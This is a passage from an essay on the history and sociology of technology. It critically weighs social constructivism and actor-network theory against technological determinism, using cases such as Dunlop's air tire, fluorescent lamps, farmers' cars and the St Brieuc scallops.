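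The mild position describes the case much better. A small wheel with direct drive could not physically go fast, which left at least two ways to gain speed, a big wheel or a geared one. Within those limits, what riders wanted affected what makers tried. Brey notes that one can claim that technologies have interpretive flexibility and that innovation leaves room for social choice without going beyond mild constructivism. A historian can therefore keep the most useful ideas in the bicycle study and drop the ban on mentioning how the machines performed.

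But the mild position is also less of a threat to determinism. Once a historian accepts that performance helps to explain success, how much it explains is an empirical question. For bicycles it probably explains a good deal, because riders raced them often and in public. The French journalist Louis Baudry de Saunier, whom Ritchie quotes, called racing "the best school of instruction for bicycle makers".

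### Clayton's challenge

In his 2002 *Technology and Culture* article "SCOT: Does It Answer?", Clayton challenged the historical accuracy of the bicycle account. He edited *The Boneshaker*, the journal of a club for enthusiasts of old cycles, and knew the machines well. Bijker and Pinch defended their approach in a reply, "SCOT Answers, Other Questions". Teachers have since taught the exchange as part of the case. *The Social Construction of Technology*, sociology course notes from UMSL, tells students to read it alongside the story of the safety bicycle.

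Ritchie found that, from about 1920 to 1970, popular histories of cycling repeated many factual errors and the early history of the sport and the industry was not well researched. Anyone who relied on such books in the early 1980s risked repeating their mistakes.

How much an error matters depends on how the case is used. Pinch and Bijker called the function of their model "primarily heuristic", meaning that it helps historians notice groups and problems they might otherwise overlook, and a wrong date does little harm to that purpose. Ritchie's own work supports this, since he thanks Clayton as a tireless reader of his text and still finds the idea of relevant social groups helpful, though he adds that the approach is "not without its problems" as scholars have applied it to the bicycle.

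The argument for contingency is much more vulnerable to factual error, because it depends on particulars such as why the Bicyclette failed, whom its maker hoped to sell it to and how good the rival machines were. If Pinch and Bijker got these wrong, the concepts of SCOT could still be sound, but the best-known evidence against determinism would not be. Norcliffe, who accepts that technology is socially constructed, also complains that the key concepts are so general that a questionable application of them is hard to refute. Different groups see almost any machine differently, so a historian who looks for interpretive flexibility will nearly always find some, even where one design was always going to win.

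## Closure and the fixing of designs

By 1900 hardly anyone argued about what a bicycle should look like. If different groups once saw such different things in it, constructivists need to explain how the argument ended and why one design remained. They call the end of disagreement about what an artifact is for and whether it works **closure**, and the gradual process by which people come to take one design for granted **stabilization**.

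Closure happens group by group, so racing cyclists may stop arguing about a tire while engineers still think it absurd. Stabilization is a matter of degree and often shows in language. Several machines once had an equal claim to be called "the bicycle", and *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes stabilization as the process by which people came to see one of them as the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker tend to use the two terms interchangeably, but a machine's design can stay the same while people find new uses for it and argue over them.

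Closure requires only that the relevant social groups see the problem as solved, even if it has not been solved in the ordinary sense. Pinch and Bijker name two ways this can happen.

### Declaring a problem solved

In rhetorical closure, somebody persuades people that a problem no longer exists. Pinch and Bijker take their clearest example from physics. In 1967 Robert Dicke of Princeton reported that the Sun is slightly wider at its equator than from pole to pole. The claim was controversial because a flattened Sun could account for part of an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and physicists counted Einstein's explanation of that oddity as a triumph for his theory of gravity. Henry Hill's later measurements contradicted Dicke's. Whenever the question came up, physicists cited Hill, although nobody had explored the possible loopholes in his experiment. A "knockdown" result of this kind usually persuades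 the wider community more than the few specialists who know its weaknesses.

Their example from technology is an advertisement for the Facile, one of the lowered bicycles of the 1880s. It asked cyclists why they would risk "limbs and lives on high Machines" when a Facile with a 40-inch or 42-inch wheel offered "almost absolute safety". But engineers knew the rider still sat dangerously high and far forward.

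The Facile advertisement is a poor example of rhetorical closure. Pinch and Bijker present the advertisement as an attempt to end the argument about the high-wheeler by calling it safe, but the advertiser was plainly saying that high machines were dangerous and offering a lower one. The attempt also failed, as riders still wanted a safer bicycle and within a few years were buying machines like the Rover. Anyone who doubted the Facile's safety could test it by riding one. Rhetorical closure ought to work better where customers cannot check the claim, as with the Patriot missile.

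### The air tire

The second mechanism, closure by redefinition, changes the problem that an artifact is supposed to solve. The example is the air-filled tire that John Boyd Dunlop, a veterinary surgeon in Belfast, patented in 1888.

On Pinch and Bijker's account, Dunlop offered the air tire as a cure for vibration, and three groups rejected it. Most engineers thought it a theoretical and practical monstrosity. The public found it ugly, and messenger boys "guffawed at the sausage tyre". Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not consider vibration a problem. When a racing bicycle appeared with air tires, the crowd laughed until it outpaced every rival. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against low machines with air tires, and no serious racer would use any other tire. According to Road Bike Rider, Willie Hume won all four events he entered on air tires in Belfast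 on May 18, 1889, and then all but one of his races in Liverpool.

Pinch and Bijker conclude that the tire's meaning had changed from a remedy for vibration to a way of going as fast as possible. They add that this closure was neither "natural" nor logically necessary. People could have said that speed was not what mattered most in a bicycle, or that a smooth track was a poor test of speed on the road.

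Dunlop's own recollections complicate the story. In a newspaper interview about twenty-one years later, reprinted in Papers Past's *An Idea That Revolutionised the World*, he said he set out to make a tire that would flatten on the road and intercept vibration. But he also recalled telling his son, before taking out the patent, that the tires would make the boy's tricycle much faster than his friends' machines. The boy won his race easily. The Irish Times' *Past Imperfect* likewise reports that Dunlop hoped for a tire that would be fast on all kinds of surfaces. An inventor's memories at a banquet honoring his invention are not the best evidence, but if they are roughly right, speed was part of the tire's meaning before any sporting cyclist laughed at it.

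Vibration and speed are also more closely related than the story implies. On a rough surface, a hard tire lifts the bicycle and rider over every stone, which uses energy that would otherwise move them forward. A soft tire gives way around the stone. National Museums Scotland describes an early experiment in which Dunlop rolled an air-tired wheel and one of his son's metal wheels across his yard, and the air-tired wheel did far better. He was testing how well a wheel rolls, which matters to racers as much as to riders who want comfort.

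Could the tire's speed itself explain its success? For the racers, it is hard to resist that conclusion.

The sportsmen had always wanted speed, so their problem did not change. They changed their minds about the tire because it won races. A racer who still thought it ridiculous would have lost to one who used it.

Pinch and Bijker are right that this was not logically necessary, but hardly anything in history is, and a determinist does not have to claim that it was. Likelihood is more useful to consider, and racers were surely unlikely to go on refusing a faster tire.

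The public's acceptance of the tire is harder to explain. Pinch and Bijker say that speed won over ordinary people too, but they offer little evidence, and anyone riding a low bicycle on bad roads could have accepted the tire for Dunlop's original purpose, reducing vibration. Rooney's *Good vibrations* describes another remedy, the Whippet of 1885, whose makers advertised its sprung frame as insulating the rider from all vibration. If comfort had been all that mattered, sprung frames might have kept more of the market. The races may therefore have helped to decide between two cures for vibration, a smaller role than redefining the problem.

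### A lamp that nobody had built

*Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law 1992) collects studies of how technologies take their form, including Bijker's history of the fluorescent lamp. That history relies on the technological frame, a concept he had added to the theory. A frame consists of the goals, theories, tests and ways of solving problems that a group shares in dealing with an artifact. It shapes what the group does with the artifact, and the artifact can change the frame.

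General Electric and Westinghouse began selling fluorescent lamps in the United States in April 1938. The lamps were sold for colored lighting, partly because the designers of the coming New York World's Fair wanted it. Within half a year, lamp companies were also advertising white fluorescent light as a highly efficient replacement for ordinary bulbs. This alarmed the electricity companies, which had long promoted the two manufacturers' bulbs in return for help in selling more power. A Westinghouse memorandum estimated that the electricity companies received 80 cents of each dollar a customer spent on ordinary lighting, but would get only 44 cents of each dollar spent on fluorescent lighting. The lamp makers' share would rise from 4 cents to 24.

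In April 1939 the two sides met at General Electric's lamp headquarters in Cleveland. They agreed to promote fluorescent lamps for general lighting only once equipment could provide 50 to 100 footcandles, a measure of the light falling on a surface. The average at the time was probably about 15. The arithmetic shows why the electricity companies liked this. If a new lamp gives *k* times as much light per watt, and a room gets *m* times as much light as before, then

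new electricity use = old electricity use × *m* / *k*

Raising the lighting level from 15 footcandles to 50 requires about 3.3 times as much light, so electricity sales would fall only if the new lamp were more than about 3.3 times as efficient as the old one.

Bijker counts the result as a third lamp, distinct from the colored lamp and the efficient one. The companies had designed it at a conference table, and he points out that it did not yet exist. General Electric announced that nobody should present fluorescent lamps as a way to reduce lighting costs, and later built lamps of higher wattage. The electricity companies also adjusted their theories and began to argue that human eyes had evolved in daylight and worked more naturally above 100 footcandles.

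The case is stronger than the bicycle in one respect, because letters and minutes record what the groups wanted and how they bargained. Most of these documents come from a 1942 Senate inquiry into possible antitrust violations, so they probably show more collusion than a random sample of company files would. But they make it hard to believe that engineers simply chose the best lamp. The companies also agreed to promote shields that cut the tubes' light by about 30 percent, although fluorescent tubes, unlike ordinary bulbs, hardly needed shields against glare.

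The lamp's performance still matters to the explanation. The electricity companies feared it because it actually gave more light per watt. They could bargain over how brightly to light an office, but bargaining could not change the lamp's efficiency, and they did not stop fluorescent lighting from spreading.

The people who would work under the lamps had no say in the agreement. Bijker at first doubted that women mattered to the lamp's history, but he withdrew that doubt after finding that a Westinghouse executive thought the lamp's success in homes would depend directly on "the housewife".

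### Cars in the farmyard

Closure can also be reversed. In *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), Kline and Pinch conceded that the original notion had been "a little too rigid", and they studied what American farmers did with the car.

Many farmers first treated the car as a menace that frightened horses and killed chickens. In 1909 some of them dug ditches across roads near Sacramento and trapped thirteen cars. Others had already begun using the car as a source of power. In 1903 George Schmidt, a Kansas farmer, advised readers of a farm paper to block up the rear axle and run a belt around one wheel so that the engine could drive a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Farmers also powered washing machines and cider presses this way. In 1915 a Maine farmer used his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery.

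Most manufacturers disliked farmers using cars for farm work. When a farm paper asked seven of them in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gearing that lets the two rear wheels turn at different speeds. Smaller firms saw a market, and Kline and Pinch count twenty-two that sold kits for turning a car into a tractor. Ford enjoyed the publicity at first, but as it prepared its own trucks and tractors, it told dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars. Kline and Pinch call this contractual power a closure mechanism. By the early 1950s farmers had stopped using cars for such work and were buying tractors and pickup trucks instead.

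There is very good evidence that users reopened the question of what a car was for, but weaker evidence that they reopened its design. Kline and Pinch say that makers had settled on a large car with a front engine and rear-wheel drive by 1909, and the farmyard mechanics didn't change that arrangement. Schmidt's advice came six years before that date, so the new use did not begin as a challenge to a settled design, though it continued long after the design was settled.

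Farmers gave up the jacked-up car largely because they could now afford tractors and trucks that did the job better. Cheap federal loans in the 1930s helped farmers buy them. Kline and Pinch think these better machines probably did more to end the practice than Ford's power over its dealers.

### What closure explains

Bijker and Law warn that a historian who identifies a technological trajectory, a persistent direction of improvement, must still explain why it runs one way and not another. The same warning applies to closure. To say that a design settled because the groups reached closure is to say little more than that people stopped arguing. This explains the outcome only when the historian adds what stopped them, such as a lost race or a threatened contract.

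Even then, the end of an argument does not explain why a design *stays* fixed. The racers who accepted Dunlop's tire died long ago, and most people who buy air tires today have never heard that anyone objected, so something else must lead each new generation to buy them. The reason may simply be that air tires still roll better than solid ones. Economists would add increasing returns, which make an option more attractive as more people adopt it, and the historian Thomas Hughes wrote that large technical systems acquire momentum.

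Closure best explains why a design persists when somebody keeps enforcing that closure. A month after the Cleveland meeting, an electricity executive complained about a General Electric display at the World's Fair that compared a fluorescent lamp with an ordinary bulb of the same wattage, and General Electric withdrew it. Bijker also says that after 1974 offices could remove up to half of their original tubes without harming the clerks' working conditions. If so, offices were brightly lit more because of the bargain than because clerks needed that much light to see.

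Closure is as hard to refute as interpretive flexibility. A constructivist can call a settled design closure and a renewed argument the return of interpretive flexibility. Kline and Pinch also allow rival designs to survive side by side, as jet and propeller planes do. To make a claim that could be refuted, a constructivist would have to predict which groups will prevail and what they will choose, or predict that designs will differ between countries where the balance of groups differs.

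Bicycle tires offer a rough test of the second prediction. American bicycles long had single-tube tires, unlike bicycles elsewhere. Cycle Publishing calls this disastrous for American cycling, because tires account for a bicycle's most costly and troublesome routine maintenance. So the kind of air-filled tire varied between countries, and an inferior kind could last, but Americans still used air-filled tires. A country that raced bicycles, could buy rubber and still preferred solid tires would be much better evidence for Pinch and Bijker.

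The rival explanation, that the faster machine wins, can also fail. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure beat the world hour record on a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals lying back. The next year cycling's international federation excluded recumbents from its races. Officials could have excluded Dunlop's tire too, and a theory of closure would be predictive if it could be used to tell in advance when officials will exclude a faster design.

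## Actor-network theory

Constructivists held that a design became fixed because groups agreed on it, but groups can change their minds. In the 1980s the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour and the British sociologist John Law argued that machines, animals and materials also help hold an arrangement together, and that sociologists should describe them in the same terms as people. Their approach became known as actor-network theory.

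Law had studied Portugal's sea route to India. He attributed the small country's control of trade so far from home to sturdy ships, navigation tables simple enough for ordinary sailors, and crews drilled in using them. None would have been enough without the others, and the winds and currents mattered as much as the sailors.

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) argued that sociologists who followed Bloor's symmetry principle had applied it to nature but not to society. For them, he complained, "Nature is uncertain but Society is not". They refused to explain a scientific belief by its truth, yet they readily explained it by class interests or professional norms, which sociologists themselves dispute. His remedy was **generalized symmetry**, the rule that an observer should use a single vocabulary for the natural and social sides of a controversy. He also refused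 to decide in advance who the actors were or what they wanted, since they were often arguing about that.

### Scallops and fishermen

Callon chose the vocabulary of **translation**, the work by which one actor convinces or compels others to pursue their goals by way of his own. Latour gives an example in "Technology is society made durable", a chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law 1991). In August 1864 Louis Pasteur asked the French education minister for 2,500 francs to study fermentation in wine country. Pasteur began his letter with wine exports and a trade treaty with England, then turned to how little chemists knew about wine, and finally to the microscopic organism he wanted to study. If the minister cared about exports, he now had a reason to pay for Pasteur's trip. Pasteur cautioned that there might be no immediate practical results.

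Callon's own case concerns the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. By the early 1970s overfishing, starfish and hard winters had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, and the catch at St Brieuc was falling. Three marine researchers had seen scallop farming in Japan, where larvae anchored themselves to collectors hung in the sea, grew there in safety, and then spent two or three years on the seabed before harvest. They wanted to try this at St Brieuc. Callon divides their efforts into four moments, which can overlap.

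In **problematization**, the researchers defined the problem so that everyone involved needed their research. The French scallop was a different species from the Japanese one, and nobody knew whether its larvae anchored at all. The researchers argued that the fishermen needed the answer to protect their long-term income, other scientists needed it to advance their knowledge, and the scallops needed it to survive. This made the research project what Callon calls an obligatory passage point.

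**Interessement** means placing something between an ally and whatever might draw it away. For the larvae, this was a fine netted bag that let water through but kept out starfish. For the fishermen, it was a series of meetings where the researchers showed graphs of the declining stock.

**Enrolment** succeeds when the allies take up the roles prepared for them. The larvae anchored better in the inner bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and grew more slowly on straw or broom, which blocked the flow of water. Callon calls the researchers' adjustments a negotiation with the scallops. The number of anchored larvae never reached Japanese levels and some collectors caught nothing, but scientific colleagues accepted the result on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

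In **mobilization**, a few come to represent many. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates for all the fishermen. At Brest in November 1974, the researchers used tables and graphs to speak for both.

The arrangement then failed. In later years the collectors stayed empty. The young scallops from the one successful season grew in a protected part of the bay until fishermen dredged them up on a Christmas Eve, which Taylor (2005) dates to 1976. Callon describes both events as dissidence, in which those represented disowned their representatives.

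The parallel between larvae and fishermen is useful because it shows that the researchers made the same mistake twice, trusting a small sample of each. But Callon goes further and compares the anchoring of larvae to voting. Unlike a larva, a fisherman can understand a plan, agree to it and break his word. The researchers acted on this difference after the two failures, modifying the collectors for the scallops and launching an information campaign for the fishermen. Anyone who took the common vocabulary too seriously might have chosen the wrong remedies.

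"Dissidence" also does little to explain why the larvae stopped anchoring. The researchers suggested causes as different as water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, and the word fits all of them.

### The electric car and the black box

Callon's *Society in the Making* (1987) examines a French electric car known as the VEL. In the early 1970s, engineers at Électricité de France (EDF), the national electricity company, planned both the car and the society that would use it. They expected people to tire of the private car as a status symbol and to want clean, modest transport. Improved lead batteries would power public vehicles first. Fuel cells, which make electricity from a fuel such as hydrogen, would later let private cars reach 90 kilometers an hour. Another company would make the motors, ministries would subsidize interested towns, and Renault, which hoped to be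 Europe's largest carmaker, would assemble the chassis and build the bodies.

For about three years nobody openly opposed the plan. Renault knew little about electrochemistry and hurried to hire laboratories with that expertise. At first the experts confirmed EDF's forecasts.

But fuel cells need a catalyst, and platinum was too expensive for a mass market. The cheaper catalysts soon became contaminated and ruined the cells. Renault's engineers also attacked the plan. They pointed out that another proposed power source, the zinc-air battery, would need service stations all over the country to change its fluid, and asked who would take on the oil companies. They added that protests against the car had died down, and that better buses and cleaner engines could meet most of the complaints. Within months, hardly anyone believed in the VEL.

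Callon treats the contaminated catalysts and Renault's resistance as the same kind of event, because EDF had assigned roles to both the catalysts and Renault, and neither fulfilled them. He calls the whole arrangement an actor network, a set of linked people and things that acts as one but whose members may redefine themselves and their links at any time. A sociologist who studied only consumers, ministries and companies would have missed part of the reason for the failure.

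This is right about what an explanation has to include, but the difference between the two failures still mattered to EDF, which could have offered Renault a better contract but could not negotiate with a catalyst.

Callon also compares the engineers to two rival French sociologists. EDF's forecast resembled the work of Alain Touraine, who thought that the conflict between workers and owners was giving way to a post-industrial one, in which new social movements challenge the technocrats who run large organizations. Renault's resembled that of Pierre Bourdieu, who thought people would go on using goods to mark their status. Callon says Bourdieu turned out to be right by luck, since a cheap substitute for platinum might have rescued Touraine's theory. That is possible, but a working fuel cell would not by itself have revived the protests or made drivers indifferent to status. Callon allowed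 that EDF's failure might be temporary, and Renault has since sold electric cars. They use lithium-ion batteries, and their buyers did not have to give up private cars first. The electric car therefore did not depend on the post-industrial society that EDF's engineers had planned with it.

The case also shows what these authors mean by a **black box**, which is anything with a complicated interior that others can treat as a single, predictable unit. To EDF's planners, a fuel cell took in hydrogen and gave out electricity. Once the catalysts failed, they had to deal with hydrogen atoms, metal prices and quarrelling electrochemists. An organization can also be a black box, as when EDF treated each town as a city council that wanted less pollution. Until the earthquake, the Cypress Structure was likewise a black box to the drivers who crossed it.

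Closure requires only that people stop disagreeing, whereas a black box also depends on its parts, which can fail while everyone still agrees.

### Delegation and scripts

Latour's best-known example of how things take part in social life is a door closer, which he discusses in "Where Are the Missing Masses?", a chapter in the collection edited by Bijker and Law. People want to pass through a wall without letting in the cold, and a door allows this only if they shut it behind them. The building's owner can keep reminding them, hire a porter, or fit a mechanism that closes the door. Latour calls handing the task to the mechanism **delegation**. He suggests that we can see what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it.

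People also have to adapt to the mechanism. A strong spring can slam the door in someone's face. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but the door takes some force to open, which is hard for small children and frail old people, whom the designer may never have intended to exclude.

Brey (2005) recounts in *Artifacts as Social Agents* that hotels attached heavy weights to keys so that guests would leave them at the desk. A guest who would ignore a polite notice may still want to get rid of the weight. The weight has this effect only where there is a desk to leave the key at and someone to take it, so its influence depends on the arrangement around it. Brey therefore places actor-network theory between the view that artifacts have powers of their own and the view that people merely attribute powers to them.

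Madeleine Akrich, a colleague of Callon and Latour, called the assumptions that designers build into an object its **script**. Like a film script, it sets out who is supposed to do what. One of her examples is a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for use in poorer countries. To make it foolproof, they gave it fixed-length cables and nonstandard plugs, which kept users from tampering with it but also made the kit hard to fit to a particular room or repair with local parts. A control unit cut off the light when the battery ran low, and after complaints an electrician wired a bypass.

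Akrich compared the user the engineers had imagined with the people who actually used the kit. This method does not require describing things as rebels or traitors. It also allows for users who depart from the script, as American farmers did when they jacked up their cars to run corn shellers.

### How small actors become large

If people and things combine in this way, a government or a large company needs no special explanation. Callon and Latour (1981), in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, took their title from Thomas Hobbes, who described the sovereign as an artificial person authorized by a multitude to act for them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

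1. Actors differ greatly in size, but a sociologist should not assume these differences at the start, because they are what needs explaining.
2. An actor grows by enrolling others, so that it can speak and act for them.
3. It stays large by putting these relations into black boxes, such as contracts, buildings and machines, which it does not have to renegotiate every day.
4. A large actor is therefore a small one that sits on top of many black boxes.
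5. So there is no separate macro level above the actors.

They compared humans with baboons, which have few durable tools and must keep renewing their alliances in person. A human ruler can rely on walls, uniforms and written laws.

The VEL illustrates the first four steps well. While EDF, the electricity company, kept its allies, it was large enough to cast Renault as a maker of car bodies. When EDF lost them, Renault was again the stronger of the two. The last step needs more support, because showing how a large actor was assembled does not rule out anything happening on a larger scale than its dealings with others. Latour (1999) kept to this position, insisting that the "network" in the theory's name did not refer to a Society, "the Big Animal that makes sense of local interactions".

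The black boxes also explain why some arrangements last. Callon developed the point in another chapter of Law's 1991 collection, on what he called techno-economic networks. A translation becomes irreversible to the extent that it shapes later translations and people can no longer return to a time when it was one option among several. Standards help make translations irreversible. Once makers, suppliers and customers all work to the same measurements, each can predict what the others will do, and anyone who wants a change must persuade many of them at once.

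Renault's objection to the zinc-air battery fits this account. The gasoline car already had filling stations, mechanics and oil companies, while the electric car needed a new network before drivers could safely leave town. For Callon, irreversibility is a matter of degree, so a strong enough coalition can still undo it. Latour wrote in the same collection that an actor's history can become "a nature" and perhaps later history again.

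But the theory gives little help in predicting which networks will last. Latour admits that predictions from an actor's past behavior work for "those cases that interest us the least", where the innovation is already a black box. For newer projects, he proposes comparing what an innovator says others want with what those others say they want. For example, Pasteur's grant would be in doubt if the minister turned out to care more about silk than wine. This test is sensible for people but harder to apply to nonhuman actors such as yeast, because somebody else has to report what the yeast is doing.

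### The quarrel with Collins and Yearley

Harry Collins and the sociologist Steven Yearley seized on that difficulty in *Epistemological chicken* (1992). The title refers to the game in which children dare one another to run across a road in front of traffic. Collins and Yearley thought their colleagues were competing to take the most radical position, and that treating things as actors was a mistake that this competition had produced.

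Their best argument is that a sociologist can interview fishermen and judge what they say about themselves, but to find out what scallops do, must either become a marine biologist or accept what marine biologists report. Callon accepted the reports. His account of the larvae comes from the researchers' papers, and he treats some of their statements as settled because nobody contradicted them. So although the theory sounded more radical than Collins's relativism, in practice it gave scientists back the authority to say what nature is like. The critics made a similar complaint about the door closer, arguing that imagining how people would manage without a device is an ordinary way to explain its usefulness, and that historians of technology had never needed a new theory to do it.

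Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied to what they took to be charges of naturalism and technical determinism. The title refers to the University of Bath, where Collins taught. Callon and Latour argued that their critics imagined a single line with nature at one end and society at the other, so that any influence granted to things had to be taken from people. They added that nobody has direct access to society either, so a sociologist who explains a scientific result by interests or negotiation takes those on trust, just as a naturalist takes the scallops on trust. They wanted to explain how both the natural facts and the social groups became settled. Collins and Yearley published a rejoinder in *Science as Practice and Culture*, the collection that contained both earlier papers.

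Collins and Yearley were right that actor-network theory offers no special access to things, but this is a serious problem only for someone who refuses to rely on scientists. A historian can accept, with ordinary caution, that the larvae did not anchor and the catalysts became contaminated. Callon and Latour were right that the story is unintelligible without such facts, and Collins's rule of method would make the failure of the VEL very hard to explain.

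Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "actor" means. A catalyst is plainly an actor if the word covers anything whose presence changes the outcome, but not if an actor must have aims and be answerable for what it does. Callon needs only the weaker meaning for his explanations, but words such as "betrayal" and "negotiation" suggest the stronger one.

### A role for things, but not for technology as a whole

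The charge of technical determinism was partly justified. Actor-network theorists accept a local version of the impact thesis, in which a particular thing in a particular setting can change what people do. They also allow for physical constraints that Pinch and Bijker's stated principles would exclude. The contaminated catalysts are close to what Heilbroner meant by a lack of material competence, because EDF could imagine the car but could not yet make its power source cheaply enough.

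Actor-network theorists reject the claim that technology as a whole drives society. Latour holds that technology and society are not two separate things, so one cannot act on the other. He suggests reserving the word "technology" for the moment when a social arrangement becomes stable, and he treats domination as "an effect not a cause". Bijker and Law also reject the thesis that technology develops by an internal logic. They write that technologies "are not possessed of an inherent momentum" and are shaped by the pressures on them.

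The case studies support the claim about particular things much better than they support this rejection. Callon shows that the VEL failed through a series of specific events, but a determinist such as Ellul made a claim about the sum of many projects. Latour rules out that claim in advance by saying there is no need to look for "mysterious or global causes outside networks", and that anything missing from an explanation is only missing description. If competition were pushing hundreds of companies in the same direction, a sociologist who followed one of them would still see a contract, a failed part and an argument with a rival. *What has become of critique* similarly complains that the theory's flat approach is poorly suited to studying social structures.

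## How technological determinism became a term of criticism

Studies of bicycles, lamps and scallops cover only a few cases, but many scholars took such work to have settled the general question of technological determinism. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes how determinism spread widely through the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War. Some writers praised technology for modernizing people, and others blamed it for a crisis of culture. Scholars have since largely abandoned this approach. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg adds that it is no longer "acceptable" to deduce social consequences from a technology that supposedly develops along a single track.

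"Determinist" became something of an insult. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, cites Ronald Kline, who studied the farmers' cars with Pinch, as saying that some academics use the term as a pejorative for anyone who seems to overstate technology's influence. The sociologist Michael Lynch called determinism a straw position that critics set up because it is easy to knock down.

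### A search of three journals

In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe reviewed how scholars had written about the idea. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading journals, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*, and took the twenty highest-ranked results from each. He judged that "technological determinism" is mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of theory and finding.

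Dafoe reviewed sixty references, a small sample that was not random because a search engine's ranking determined which ones were included. But the choice of search term probably matters more than the sample size. The search would miss a historian who argues that machine tools reorganized factory work but never uses the term. If critics use the term more often than sympathizers do, the search will mostly find critics. Such a review can therefore show how scholars in the field use the term, but it is weaker evidence of how many of them accept some of the ideas the term covers.

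### Still settled in 2026

Recent articles still treat the matter as settled. In *Acting Upon Us* (2026), Tudge and Schmitt write that STS and neighboring disciplines have "conclusively rejected" determinism, which they define as the idea that technology alone shapes society. Determinism in that sense is easy to reject, and Heilbroner would have rejected it too. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls social construction the "reigning paradigm" among scholars, but complains that almost every influential American who speaks about AI contradicts it.

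The rejection has also spread to computing. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a work on information retrieval, the field behind search engines, describes a "critical frame" that rejects determinism and holds that technology and society shape each other. A soft determinist could also accept that the two shape each other.

A few writers are less ready to dismiss determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) grants that determinism helps writers of AI scenarios identify physical constraints and probable paths, but faults it for understating the role of institutions and interests. Zachary himself ends by calling for a "fundamental reconsideration", because he thinks the constraints that technological systems impose deserve more attention. Clive Lawson observes that one of the few things recent writers on technology agree on is that determinism is false, and he suspects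 that this agreement hides a problem.

Another reason for unease, according to Dotson, is that if hardly any scholar ever believed in strict, lawlike determinism, decades of case studies had the wrong target, at least politically.

### The argument behind the consensus

Scholars seldom write out the argument that is supposed to have refuted determinism. Feenberg comes close when he says that alternative designs exist, that they may have different social effects, and that many groups try to influence the choice among them. To conclude that technology has no direction of its own, a constructivist needs something like this:

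1. At the design junctions that constructivists studied, more than one workable option existed. (A design junction is a point at which makers could have gone more than one way.)
2. Social groups, not technical merit, explain which option won.
3. What holds of these episodes also holds of the long run.
4. So technology has no direction of its own.

The constructivist argument depends on an easily overlooked step from single episodes to the long run. Suppose an industry passes through ten design junctions. At each one, people choose on political grounds between two designs, both 10 percent more efficient than the machine they replace. There are then 1,024 possible histories, and technical merit explains none of the choices between designs. Yet in every history, the last machine is about 2.6 times as efficient as the original. To exclude this possibility, constructivists would have to show that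 the options usually led in different directions, or that people could often refuse the improvement altogether.

Constructivists would also have to show that the junctions they studied were typical. They studied episodes that people had argued about, and Collins chose such episodes on purpose. When one design was plainly better than the rest, people probably argued less, which left less for a sociologist to study. The published cases may therefore make technology look more open than it usually is.

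Dotson offers a shorter argument against what he calls technological imperatives, the belief that people ought to build whatever they can. If such imperatives held, he writes, people would have realized every innovation that was at least economically feasible, yet many promising technologies failed. This is a fair reply to the claim that people build everything they can, but it does not address the more modest claim that some improvements are very hard to refuse.

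Even if the numbered argument succeeds, it refutes only the internal-logic thesis. In *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) acknowledge that determinism "contains a partial truth" as a theory of society. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could strike hard without falling off, which made mounted combat far more effective. Mounted combat also became expensive, because the warriors needed horses, armor and long training, and White thought that feudal society arose to support them. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. They conclude that technology is one cause among many, and that the serious mistake is to think it changes independently and then acts on society from outside.

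The sections that follow test the three premises against evidence from history, economics and political science.

### Does determinism make people passive?

MacKenzie and Wajcman give a political reason for caring about that mistake. If people think technology just changes, they ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it, so a vital part of their lives drops out of public debate.

Dotson calls determinism a governing mentality, a set of barely examined assumptions that influences which choices people consider thinkable. He takes an example from the historian Shane Hamilton's study of the word "agribusiness" in the mid-twentieth-century United States. Powerful people used the word to present large, centralized, industrial farming as the next stage of progress. Once the public had accepted it, Dotson argues, few people asked whether industrial farming was a good idea. He claims only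 that the language was "one factor" in later farm policy, which is sensible because large farms would have wanted subsidies regardless of the language used.

Tudge and Schmitt call determinism a useful narrative for the few who have concentrated wealth and power through technology, because it makes their choices look inevitable. Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling likewise call the appearance of determinism "convenient" for concentrated interests, as reported in the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026). *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about a predetermined path for AI narrow the policy debate to extreme scenarios.

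Even if all of this is true, it does not make determinism false. It is true that everybody dies, even though life insurers profit from that belief and it may make some people gloomy and passive.

The passivity argument also cannot be used as a premise against determinism, because it depends, at least in part, on determinism being false. People lose something by being passive only if they could have changed the outcome by acting. So critics need to show that technology was open to choice before they can complain that a false belief kept people from choosing.

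Dotson describes how belief in technological determinism could make it true. If citizens and officials think that government should merely adapt people to new machines, then technologies "really do come to determine or govern societies". This is close to Winner's idea of sleepwalking. A determinist could accept it as an account of how technology came to have so much influence, although it implies that people might stop thinking this way.

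Companies do not need determinism to escape control either. Dotson also criticizes "permissionless innovation", a phrase he traces to Vinton Cerf of Google. Its defenders say that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. They partly accept that nobody can predict a technology's consequences, and they treat this as a reason to leave innovators alone. Persuading everybody that the future is not predetermined might therefore do little damage to the companies that sell technology.

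### Drones over Canberra

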